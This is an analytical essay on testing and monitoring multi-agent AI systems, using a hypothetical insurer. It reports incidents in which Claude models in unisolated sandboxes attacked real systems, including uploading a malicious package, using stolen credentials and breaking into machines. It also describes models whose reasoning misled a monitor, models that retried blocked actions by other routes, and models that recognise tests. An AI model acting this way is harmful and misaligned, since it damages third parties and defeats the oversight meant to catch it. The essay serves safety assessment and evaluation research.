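A sandbox protects outsiders only if it is isolated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which the sandbox was not isolated. The company was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models in exercises with fictional targets, and told the models they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test environments, which an outside partner built, connected to the internet. In seven runs, the models broke into or attacked real systems.

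Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but the command for doing so didn't work. The model then broke into another organisation's machine.

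Anthropic at first thought that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded more to whether it had permission. It acted against the real company in 69% of unaltered restarts and in 67% when researchers added evidence that the company was real. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

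The insurer should therefore tell its agents what they may do in every environment and enforce those limits in software. Telling them that a test isn't real gives them a reason to ignore the limits, so the test provides little evidence about how they would handle live claims.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of those tests had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution, which is a gap in content validity. The company has since built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. Since the model was right, the simulation can't show how it would act if it thought the situation was real.

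In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The review had missed some runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

These incidents involved single agents that were attempting to hack and lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, so they do not indicate how often an insurer's agents would misbehave. The analysis is also Anthropic's own, although METR has agreed to investigate independently. Isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it is not enough on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised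 actions.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

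A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote that they were being tested, but considers it likely that they sometimes knew. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations. Searching the agents' messages for the word "test" is therefore a poor way to check whether they recognised one.

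A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual, and another in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests. Kaplan also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that a safety claim should specify which kind of awareness its makers measured.

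Suppose the insurer's agents recognise the sandbox in 80% of runs and are more careful when they do. Only 600 of its 3,000 clean runs then show how they behave in normal use, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If they always recognise it, the runs provide no direct evidence about normal use. The error can also go the other way, because agents may act more recklessly when they recognise that a run has no real consequences. The insurer doesn't know how often its agents recognise the sandbox or which way this changes their behaviour, so it can't correct its result with a formula.

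Testers can look for clues that would let the agents recognise a test. They could show the agents' model 200 traces from the sandbox and 200 from the pilot, and ask which came from the pilot. If the model can distinguish them, testers should find out which clues it used, perhaps old dates or overly tidy estimates. If it can't, that is mildly reassuring, although Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions affects how much awareness a test reveals. A stronger method is to mix test claims into the live workload and have the bank hold any resulting payments. The agents then have fewer clues, and testers can compare their behaviour with the sandbox results.

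### How evidence expires

Suppose that the insurer completes all four stages. Its evidence describes the system on launch day, and several kinds of change can make it out of date:

| What changes | Example | Evidence that may lapse | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The settlement agent collects 400 notes on past disputes | How it treats disputed items | Tests of the payment cap |
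| Tools | The parts database starts to include tax in its prices | Pricing accuracy | Coverage checks |
| Membership | A sixth agent arranges hire cars | All results for the whole group | Tests of each original agent on inputs that stay the same |
| Outside agents | Several repair shops adopt a better bargaining model | Bargaining tests | Tests on estimates written by people |

Changes in memory are easy to overlook because the version number stays the same. Richard and colleagues support reopening the assurance of the whole group when a new agent joins, even if that agent passed its own tests.

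Suppliers can also change how a model behaves. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The insurer's own settings also matter. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One model reasoned before answering, and its answers hardly changed even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. When he switched its reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice. He induced this drift deliberately and measured it in chat, so the size of the effect may not carry over to insurance agents. But an insurer that shortens its agents' reasoning to save money should retest them.

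*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that unsafe behaviour can also appear while the model, configuration, tools and credentials all stay the same. For example, an unusual claim might produce an interaction that no test included.

The distinction between change and ordinary variation matters under the EU's AI Act, which defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that providers can't distinguish such a change from normal variation unless they define and record the running system's state, including its memory and choice of tools.

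*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes lowering an agent's certified score over time by multiplying it by e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the time since certification and λ sets the speed of decline. If the score halves every 90 days, a score of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 90 days and 0.2 after 180. Random audits, which become more likely as time passes, would catch some problems sooner. The proposal forces people to retest, but λ is a policy choice, and the formula doesn't account for whether the agents have changed.

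*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) instead schedules fresh measurements. At each audit, agents judge whether a term applies to a new sample of events, and the term loses its certification if the upper bound on their disagreement is too high. The insurer and its network of shops could audit the term "authorised" this way each quarter.

### Three ways to trigger a retest

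The insurer could retest on fixed dates, and also when someone declares a change, when the agents' behaviour changes, or when the agents stop agreeing with a frozen copy of the system.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declared change | Planned updates to models, instructions, tools or members | Growing memory, and changes that suppliers or repair shops don't announce |
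| Change in behaviour | Any change that affects a monitored measure, whatever its cause | Changes that no measure reflects, and harm done before the alarm |
| Disagreement with a frozen copy | Effects of the memory built up since launch | Faults that both versions share |

Retesting on declared change is the easiest to administer, and the insurer needs it anyway. Some changes can also be approved in advance. Richard and colleagues cite the US medical device regulator, which accepts plans that authorise a limited range of later modifications. The insurer might allow monthly updates to its parts prices without a full retest, but require one for a new model.

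A change in behaviour is a useful trigger for retesting because the insurer doesn't have to know the cause beforehand. It could monitor how often the settlement agent accepts late additions, how many messages the agents exchange per claim, and how often the coverage agent asks a question. Separate measures are better than a single total. In Kaplan's preliminary tests, an overall score did not change even though two of its seven components clearly did.

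The insurer keeps a frozen copy of the system, with the models, instructions and memory as they were at launch, and regularly gives it a sample of live claims. Because both versions receive the same claims, a difference in their decisions probably comes from what the live agents have stored since launch. But if the supplier changes a hosted model, both versions may change together, so the insurer should also run the frozen copy on a fixed set of old claims and compare the results with those from launch day.

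Bargaining is harder to compare. If the frozen copy offers $900 where the live agent offered $1,000, nobody knows how the repair shop would have replied to the lower offer. Testers can compare the first offers, or let both versions bargain with the same simulated shop.

Kaplan's method for measuring drift would make these comparisons easier to interpret. The insurer first compares two identical frozen copies to measure how much they disagree. It then adds known amounts of misleading material to one copy's memory, perhaps 10, 20 and 40 false notes, and measures how much the disagreement rises. If it later finds no drift, it can state how large a change the comparison might have missed.

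### How an updating baseline hides drift

Monitoring software often compares current behaviour with the recent past, so that it can adjust to seasons and prices. This can hide behaviour that is slowly getting worse. Suppose the settlement agent accepts 20% of late additions at launch, and the share rises by one percentage point a month. If the alarm sounds only when the share is more than three points above the average of the previous three months, it will never sound, because the share is never more than two points above that average.

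In the sixth month, the agent accepts 26% of late additions. The average of the previous three months is 24%, so the difference is only two points, and it stays there every month after that. By the end of the first year, the agent accepts 32% and the alarm has never sounded. With a fixed baseline of 20%, it would have sounded in the fourth month.

Richard and colleagues recommend pairing an updating baseline, which is good at detecting sudden changes, with a fixed reference. The fixed reference will produce some false alarms. For example, repair shops may start to find more hidden damage because cars have become more complicated, and accepting more late additions could then be correct. Somebody has to investigate before resetting the fixed reference, and should record the reason for the reset. Otherwise, regular resets would hide the drift as effectively as the software did.

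### Testing what replaces human approval

Nobody approves individual payments in the final system, so the insurer relies on detecting problems, stopping the agents and undoing what they have done. It should test each of these as carefully as it tests the agents.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing detection by inserting known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the work that human overseers see, and counting how many they catch. The insurer can test its automatic monitors and on-call staff the same way, including outside working hours. If they catch all 60 planted wrongful payments, the upper bound on their miss rate for errors of that kind is 5%. For difficult past cases, Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers plenty of time to establish the right answer, then comparing it with what staff catch under a normal workload.

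As with graders, the tests should include misleading explanations. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's stated reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss problems. In another incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm it caused. The insurer could run its monitor with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm.

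Testers should also check what happens after a monitor blocks an action. In a limited number of trials, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different route and was blocked again. At the insurer, an agent whose $4,000 payment was refused might try two payments of $2,000.

Operators cannot always stop agents on command. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several kinds of agent software. Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, an operator can try to cancel a task, but "success is not guaranteed", and no single command cancels every task. CrewAI, a framework for building groups of agents, has no stop command, only limits on time and repetition. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue to work on it.

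*Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested such controls without a language model and found that actions could take effect after the software had reported a cancellation or a timeout. The insurer's dashboard could therefore show "stopped" shortly before a payment went out. The timer in a shutdown test should run until the bank's test system records the last outside effect.

The test should also run as many sub-agents as the system allows. With 40 claims in progress and three sub-agents for each, that is 120, in addition to the five main agents. Testers can crash an agent before it passes on the shutdown signal, to check that the ten-minute limit still stops the sub-agents it started.

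*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a way to test whether agents obey a request to stop. The experimenters interrupt a task after the first or second command and count any further commands. They deliver the request as a message in the conversation or within a tool's output, and run the same task without a request for comparison. The insurer should still be able to cut off payments through a control outside the agents, since a request only works if they cooperate. The insurer should also test any command that lets an agent abandon its own task, as the Opus 4.6 incident shows.

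A fast shutdown helps little if the alert comes late. The insurer's agents handle about 330 claims a day. If an alert takes 24 hours, they process about 330 claims before anyone reacts, while a 30-second shutdown adds less than one more on average. Some harm can still occur even when alerts are quick. In a stress test with 63 agents, *Airlock* reports decision times of about 0.4 seconds but also reports between 9 and 59 "tainted" effects after the alert.

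Reversal is the least dependable of the three. Agent software can often restore an earlier state of its own records, but this doesn't recover money already paid to a repair shop. It can even make matters worse. *Stop Means Stop* found that replaying a run could carry out the same action twice. Testers should restore the system just after a payment and check that the bank's test system doesn't receive a second payment.

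The insurer can list each action with its remedy and test that remedy. Staff can reopen a wrongly refused claim within minutes, although the customer may already have paid for the repair. Recovering a payment depends on the repair shop, and Reid and colleagues note that disputes between organisations move at human or legal speed. The insurer could arrange 20 recoveries with shops in its network and record how much money it gets back and how quickly. Nobody can reverse the disclosure of a customer's bank details, so the insurer has to prevent it. Holding payments for two days would make many mistakes reversible, provided the alarm usually sounds within that time.

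### Setting the thresholds

All these rules need numbers, and statistics can supply only some of them. Suppose that staff thoroughly check 1,000 claims a month, and the insurer retests if they find at least a certain number of wrongful payments. The choice is between false alarms and slow detection:

| Wrongful payments that trigger a retest | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the rate stays at 0.1% | Average time to notice, if the rate doubles to 0.2% |
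|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3 months |
| 4 | 21% | 7 months |

The table doesn't show whether a doubling should lead to a retest, a return to the pilot or the withdrawal of the system. For indirect measures, such as the number of messages per claim, the insurer doesn't even know how much change would make wrongful payments more likely. Richard and colleagues identify the lack of calibrated thresholds for retesting, reversing or withdrawing a system of agents as a primary unresolved problem. The insurer can set provisional thresholds and record what each retest finds, but it may see too few real cases of drift to calibrate them.

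## Testing whether an assurance framework works

An insurer can set a boundary, size its tests, check its records and plan its retests, as an assurance framework requires, and still not know whether people who use that framework usually reach the right verdict. One insurer assesses only a few systems and may approve them all, so the evidence has to come from studies of many systems, including some that should fail.

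### What researchers have studied so far

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped the research on validating agentic systems. They searched five databases for papers that appeared between January 2019 and March 2026, screened 4,767 records along with 49 candidates from other sources, and kept 262 papers. They then sorted the papers by main concern:

| Main concern | Papers | Share |
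|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as completing tasks and using tools correctly | 105 | 40% |
| Safety | 61 | 23% |
| Interaction between agents | 47 | 18% |
| Regulation | 35 | 13% |
| Validity over time | 14 | 5% |

Of the 47 multi-agent papers, 36 offered a benchmark, meaning a scored set of tasks. None offered an assurance case or a way to detect drift after launch and trigger a retest. A benchmark can show that one group of agents scores higher than another, but an assessor also needs an argument that connects the score to the system in use. The scores can also be inaccurate. Koch and Wellbrock cite a checklist for agent benchmarks whose makers found that design choices could misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

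The zeros may be undercounts. Mirto and colleagues counted each paper under only one concern, so a paper that made an assurance case for a group of drones might appear under safety. One reviewer assigned all the method labels, and nobody checked them. Assurance cases appear elsewhere in the map, in 20 of the 35 papers on regulation and 8 of the 14 on validity over time. Most of these came from one database, IEEE Xplore, which covers a lot of engineering work on autonomous and safety-critical systems.

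The study counts papers without grading their quality, so its totals of 105 papers on behaviour and 14 on validity over time don't show how well the methods in either category work. One careful trial could be more useful to an assessor than 30 benchmarks. The study also can't show how many researchers have tested a framework, because none of its five categories covers whether assurance verdicts are right. A reader has to look at the frameworks one by one to find that out.

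### The evidence behind five frameworks

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a nine-part procedure for governing agents. An organisation lists what its agents can do and what could go wrong, limits their permissions, runs 50 to 100 test scenarios, and combines the results into a "Risk Coverage Score". In one example, a doctor's agent and a pharmacy's agent in a hospital together authorise a prescription unintentionally, without the required oversight.

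The paper's "Validation Plan" tests the agents and their safeguards rather than the framework. Validating the score would require showing that systems with high scores later cause less harm than systems with low ones. The test scenarios also target risks that the organisation has already listed, so they may miss risks that aren't on the list. Khan and colleagues want red teams, who attack the system on purpose, to look for such gaps, and they leave benchmarks for emergent behaviour in groups of agents to future work.

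*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, software that checks each of an agent's actions just before it takes effect. It uses the agent's permissions, rules signed by the agent's owner, and a description of what the action would change on the target site. If these lead to different decisions, the software applies the strictest one. In one example, an agent has permission to launch an advertising campaign, but the owner's rules require a review, so a person has to approve the launch.

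Kaul and colleagues have also specified a benchmark that gives the correct decision for every case, and say that results will follow "in a future release". Even a perfect score would show only that AgentBound applies its rules correctly. If the insurer had no rule requiring approval of each item, AgentBound would allow the gearbox payment, and the benchmark would count that decision as correct. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the quality of its rules.

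*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) suggests giving agents more freedom in four stages as they prove reliable. It illustrates the framework with one agent that answers customers' emails, and leaves extending it to groups of agents for future work. The paper states that nobody has yet validated the framework in production or compared it with an alternative.

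The table adds two proposals from earlier sections, the trace contracts of Paduraru and colleagues and the minimum record of Koch and Wellbrock.

| Framework | Design | Worked scenario | Controlled test | Field results | Test with several autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTSAFE (Khan and colleagues) | Yes | Hospital and trading agents | Planned | None | None |
| AgentBound (Kaul and colleagues) | Yes | One advertising agent | Specified, no results yet | None | None |
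| Three-Pillar (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes | One email agent | None | None | None |
| Trace contracts (Paduraru and colleagues) | Yes | Customer support agents | Under way, no results yet | None | No results yet |
| Minimum record (Koch and Wellbrock) | Yes | One procurement agent | None | None | None |

An organisation can't cite any of the five designs as evidence that its assessors will reach correct verdicts. Publishing a design before testing it is acceptable, and most of these researchers are open about what they haven't done.

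Some newer papers report controlled tests. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) used 275 traces from five multi-agent systems, with ten types of planted fault. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations by changing one tool's response while holding the others constant. These tests measure how well software diagnoses a fault or how an agent handles one, not whether an assessor correctly decides that a system is fit to run.

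### Five studies that would help

To validate a framework, researchers would need several kinds of evidence:

| Study | What it could establish | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Independent teams assess the same assemblies | Whether the verdict depends on who makes it | Whether the verdict is right |
| Teams assess assemblies with planted faults | How often they catch faults of those kinds | How often they catch faults that nobody thought to plant |
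| Researchers follow assessed systems in use | Whether worse verdicts precede more failures | How rejected systems would have behaved |
| Other teams assess the same assemblies with a short checklist | Whether the framework's extra work improves the verdicts | Whether either method is good enough |
| Other organisations repeat the studies on other topologies | Whether the results depend on one company or arrangement | Whether they hold for arrangements nobody has tried |

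### Agreement between assessors

Suppose two teams separately apply the same framework to 60 assemblies. Both approve 27, both reject 21, and they disagree about the other 12. They agree on 80%, but Cohen's kappa is only about 0.60.

The teams may disagree because they ran different tests or because they judged the same results differently. Researchers could separate these causes by giving both teams identical test results for half the assemblies and letting each team run its own tests on the rest. If the teams disagree only when they run their own tests, the framework needs clearer testing instructions. If they also disagree about identical results, it needs clearer approval criteria.

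Mirto and colleagues did something similar when they sorted their papers. A second reviewer, who couldn't see the first one's labels, chose the same main concern for 226 of the 262 papers (kappa = 0.81). After a week, the first reviewer sorted 85 papers again, including all those they had been less sure about, and gave 73 the same label. These figures measure agreement about papers, so they don't indicate how well assessors would agree about agents. But a study of assessors should also have teams repeat some of their own assessments, because a team that can't reproduce its own verdicts is unlikely to match another team's.

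High agreement between the teams wouldn't show that their verdicts were right. If the framework requires both teams to accept any payment on a file marked as covered, both will approve the system that pays for the gearbox. Teams that use the same language model to read traces may also agree because they share its mistakes.

### A blinded trial with 60 assemblies

To measure whether verdicts are right, researchers need assemblies whose condition they know and the assessors don't. A trial based on the invented insurer could work like this:

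1. Builders make 60 versions of the five-agent system and put a serious fault into 30 of them, chosen at random.
2. They run every version for long enough to confirm that the 30 faulty ones exceed the limit on wrongful payments and the 30 sound ones don't.
3. Assessors receive the versions in random order, without knowing how many are faulty. They approve or reject each one and give their reasons.
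4. Somebody outside both groups compares the verdicts with the builders' records.

Confirmation runs are necessary because another agent might repair a planted fault every time, leaving the assembly as a whole sound, and a version without a planted fault might be faulty anyway. A limit of 10 failures in 10,000 runs requires 3,000 clean runs per version, so the 30 sound versions need at least 90,000 runs.

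Suppose that the assessors reject 24 of the 30 faulty versions, which is a detection rate of 80%. With so few versions, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for an observed share *p* among *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. If the assessors also reject 6 of the 30 sound versions, the false alarm rate is 20%, with an interval from about 10% to 37%.

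Within the trial, 24 of the 30 rejections were correct. This share would be much lower in practice if faulty systems were rare. If 5% of real systems are faulty, 1,000 assessments would produce these results on average:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Approved | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 rejections, about 17%, would be correct. This share would be about 8% at the unfavourable ends of both intervals and about 32% at the favourable ends. It also depends on how common faulty systems are, which nobody knows. If 20% of systems were faulty instead of 5%, half the rejections would be correct.

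The framework would still be useful, because an approved system would have a 1.3% chance of being faulty, down from 5% before the assessment. But a rejection would give an organisation a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. If a regulator banned every rejected system, most of the banned systems would be sound.

The assessors' reasons matter as much as their verdicts, because assessors can reject a faulty version by luck. If they rejected a fifth of all versions at random, they would reject about six of the 30 faulty ones. The researchers should therefore also count how often the assessors identified the actual fault. If they did so in 18 of their 24 correct rejections, they rejected 80% of the faulty versions but found the fault in only 60%.

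Assessors, like agents, may also behave differently when they recognise a test. They may be more careful in a trial than in ordinary work, where a client may be paying for the assessment and hoping for approval. Researchers could reduce this problem by slipping faulty assemblies into an assessment firm's normal workload, if the firm had agreed to such checks in advance.

### Comparing the framework with a checklist

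An experienced engineer with a two-page checklist might find most of the same faults in a day. To test this, the researchers could give the 60 versions to other assessors who use only the checklist. They should assign assessors to the two methods at random, so that the assessors' skill isn't mistaken for a benefit of the framework.

Suppose the checklist teams reject 21 of the 30 faulty versions, the framework teams reject 24, and each group raises six false alarms. The framework teams catch five faults that the checklist teams miss, and the checklist teams catch two that the framework teams miss. If the methods were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. If the framework's true advantage were ten percentage points, researchers would need roughly 180 faulty versions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

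The comparison should include the time each method takes. If the framework takes six weeks and the checklist takes a day, the insurer might do better to use the checklist and use the time saved for more test runs. The framework could still be worth the extra time if it has benefits that the trial doesn't measure, such as leaving records that help investigators after an accident.

Repeating the trial elsewhere matters because all 60 versions come from one insurer's system. The assessors may have learned that system's peculiarities, and the people who wrote the framework may apply it better than those who have only the written instructions. Each topology also needs its own trial, because splitting the existing one would leave too few versions of each to estimate the detection rate precisely. If 10 of the 30 faulty versions were meshes and the assessors caught eight, the 95% confidence interval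 for the detection rate in meshes would run from 49% to 94%. Different organisations should build and assess the systems in these trials.

### Why planted faults may be easier to find

The builders can plant only faults they have thought of. If they take their ideas from the published list of failures that was used to write the framework, assessors following the framework will already know where to look, and the trial will overstate how well they would do with unfamiliar faults. A planted fault also has a location, such as an altered instruction or a missing check, whereas an emergent failure may have no faulty part to find.

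Research on diagnosis suggests that some planted faults are harder to recognise than others. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, having a matching fault-free run improved identification by up to 55 percentage points when an agent had received more text than it could process, but didn't help with faults that required judgement about meaning or policy, such as an agent getting around a safeguard. An assessor of a real system usually has no fault-free version to compare it with. *AgentCheck* found that the tested agents' main weakness was bad data that produced no error, rather than tools that crashed, so a trial that planted mostly crashes would be too easy.

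*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 published failures of multi-agent systems. Most faults entered early, as bad decisions or invented facts about the state of the task, and often before the step that human labellers had called decisive. The systems detected the problem in only a third of the runs and never removed it. Yet in most of the failed runs, the record already contained evidence that would have prevented the failure if used. An assessor reading the records afterwards might therefore detect faults better than the agents did. But AI tools helped to annotate the failures, so the annotations may contain errors.

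Researchers could make the trial more realistic by including faults that arose on their own. They might build assemblies in the ordinary way, run each one many times, and keep those that fail. If 5% of assemblies are faulty, finding 30 faulty ones would take about 600 assemblies and, at 3,000 runs each, 1.8 million runs. They could reduce the number of runs by using systems that companies have withdrawn after an accident, if the companies will share them.

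As with graders, researchers should report the results for planted and natural faults separately. If assessors catch 80% of planted faults and 50% of natural ones, and half of all real faults resemble the planted ones, they would catch about 65% of faults in practice.

### Following systems after the verdict

Researchers have to follow systems after assessment to learn whether verdicts predict failures in real use, because a trial can't show this. Suppose a framework scores each system, and 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring systems run for a year. Three of the high-scoring systems and seven of the low-scoring ones have a serious failure. A good framework would produce this pattern, but a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time even if the scores were unrelated to failure.

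Rejected systems are a harder problem, because organisations don't launch them and so never learn whether the rejection was right. The insurer could let a rejected system process copies of live claims without being able to pay, while staff settled the real ones. Comparing the two sets of decisions would reveal many wrongful payments, but not how the repair shops' agents would have answered the system's offers.

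Organisations may also monitor some systems more closely because they scored low. This may prevent some failures, which would make the score look less accurate than it is. It may also reveal failures that would have gone unnoticed in a high-scoring system, which would make the score look more accurate. Researchers would need the same monitoring and definition of failure for low- and high-scoring systems.

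### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are an outside check on a real assurance argument, although they concern a developer's models and not a group of agents working at an insurer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Three of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from less pervasive kinds of misalignment.

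In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

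The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". That version contained examples withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public report might have reached a more favourable view, so a study of assessor agreement has to give every team the same access. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

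METR's agreement with the verdict is an outside reviewer's judgement, not a measurement of the risk, though the framework's supporters might count it as a success. Even a correct verdict does little to validate a method that might have produced the same verdict about a dangerous model. Suppose a method leads to a finding of "low risk" for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. Someone who was 90% sure a model was safe should be only about 91% sure after reading that finding.

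The reason for a verdict also determines how long it stays valid. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the verdict may no longer be valid when a more capable model arrives, even if every safeguard stays the same. An organisation that credited its safeguards would watch for changes in them rather than in the models. The insurer could make the same mistake if it found no wrongful payments in its first three months and credited the coverage agent, when the real reason was that repair shops had not yet started to bargain.

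A further review in November had a similar outcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR had extensive access to private data. Its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Other teams therefore can't assess that evidence themselves. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion.

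Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of outside auditing is premature, because AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but several use phrases such as "somewhat likely", which no later event could clearly show to be wrong. Claims with numerical probabilities would be easier to check. If assessors were 90% sure that each of 100 systems would stay below its limit on wrongful payments, and 30 exceeded it, they were overconfident.

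Catastrophes are too rare to test an assurance framework against, so a blinded trial is more practical. Anthropic could deliberately train a misaligned model, give it to the people who write the company's risk reports without telling them it is misaligned, and see whether they still conclude that the risk is low. Part of Anthropic's published argument already draws on experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", from which the company concludes only that severe, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" to have escaped its notice.
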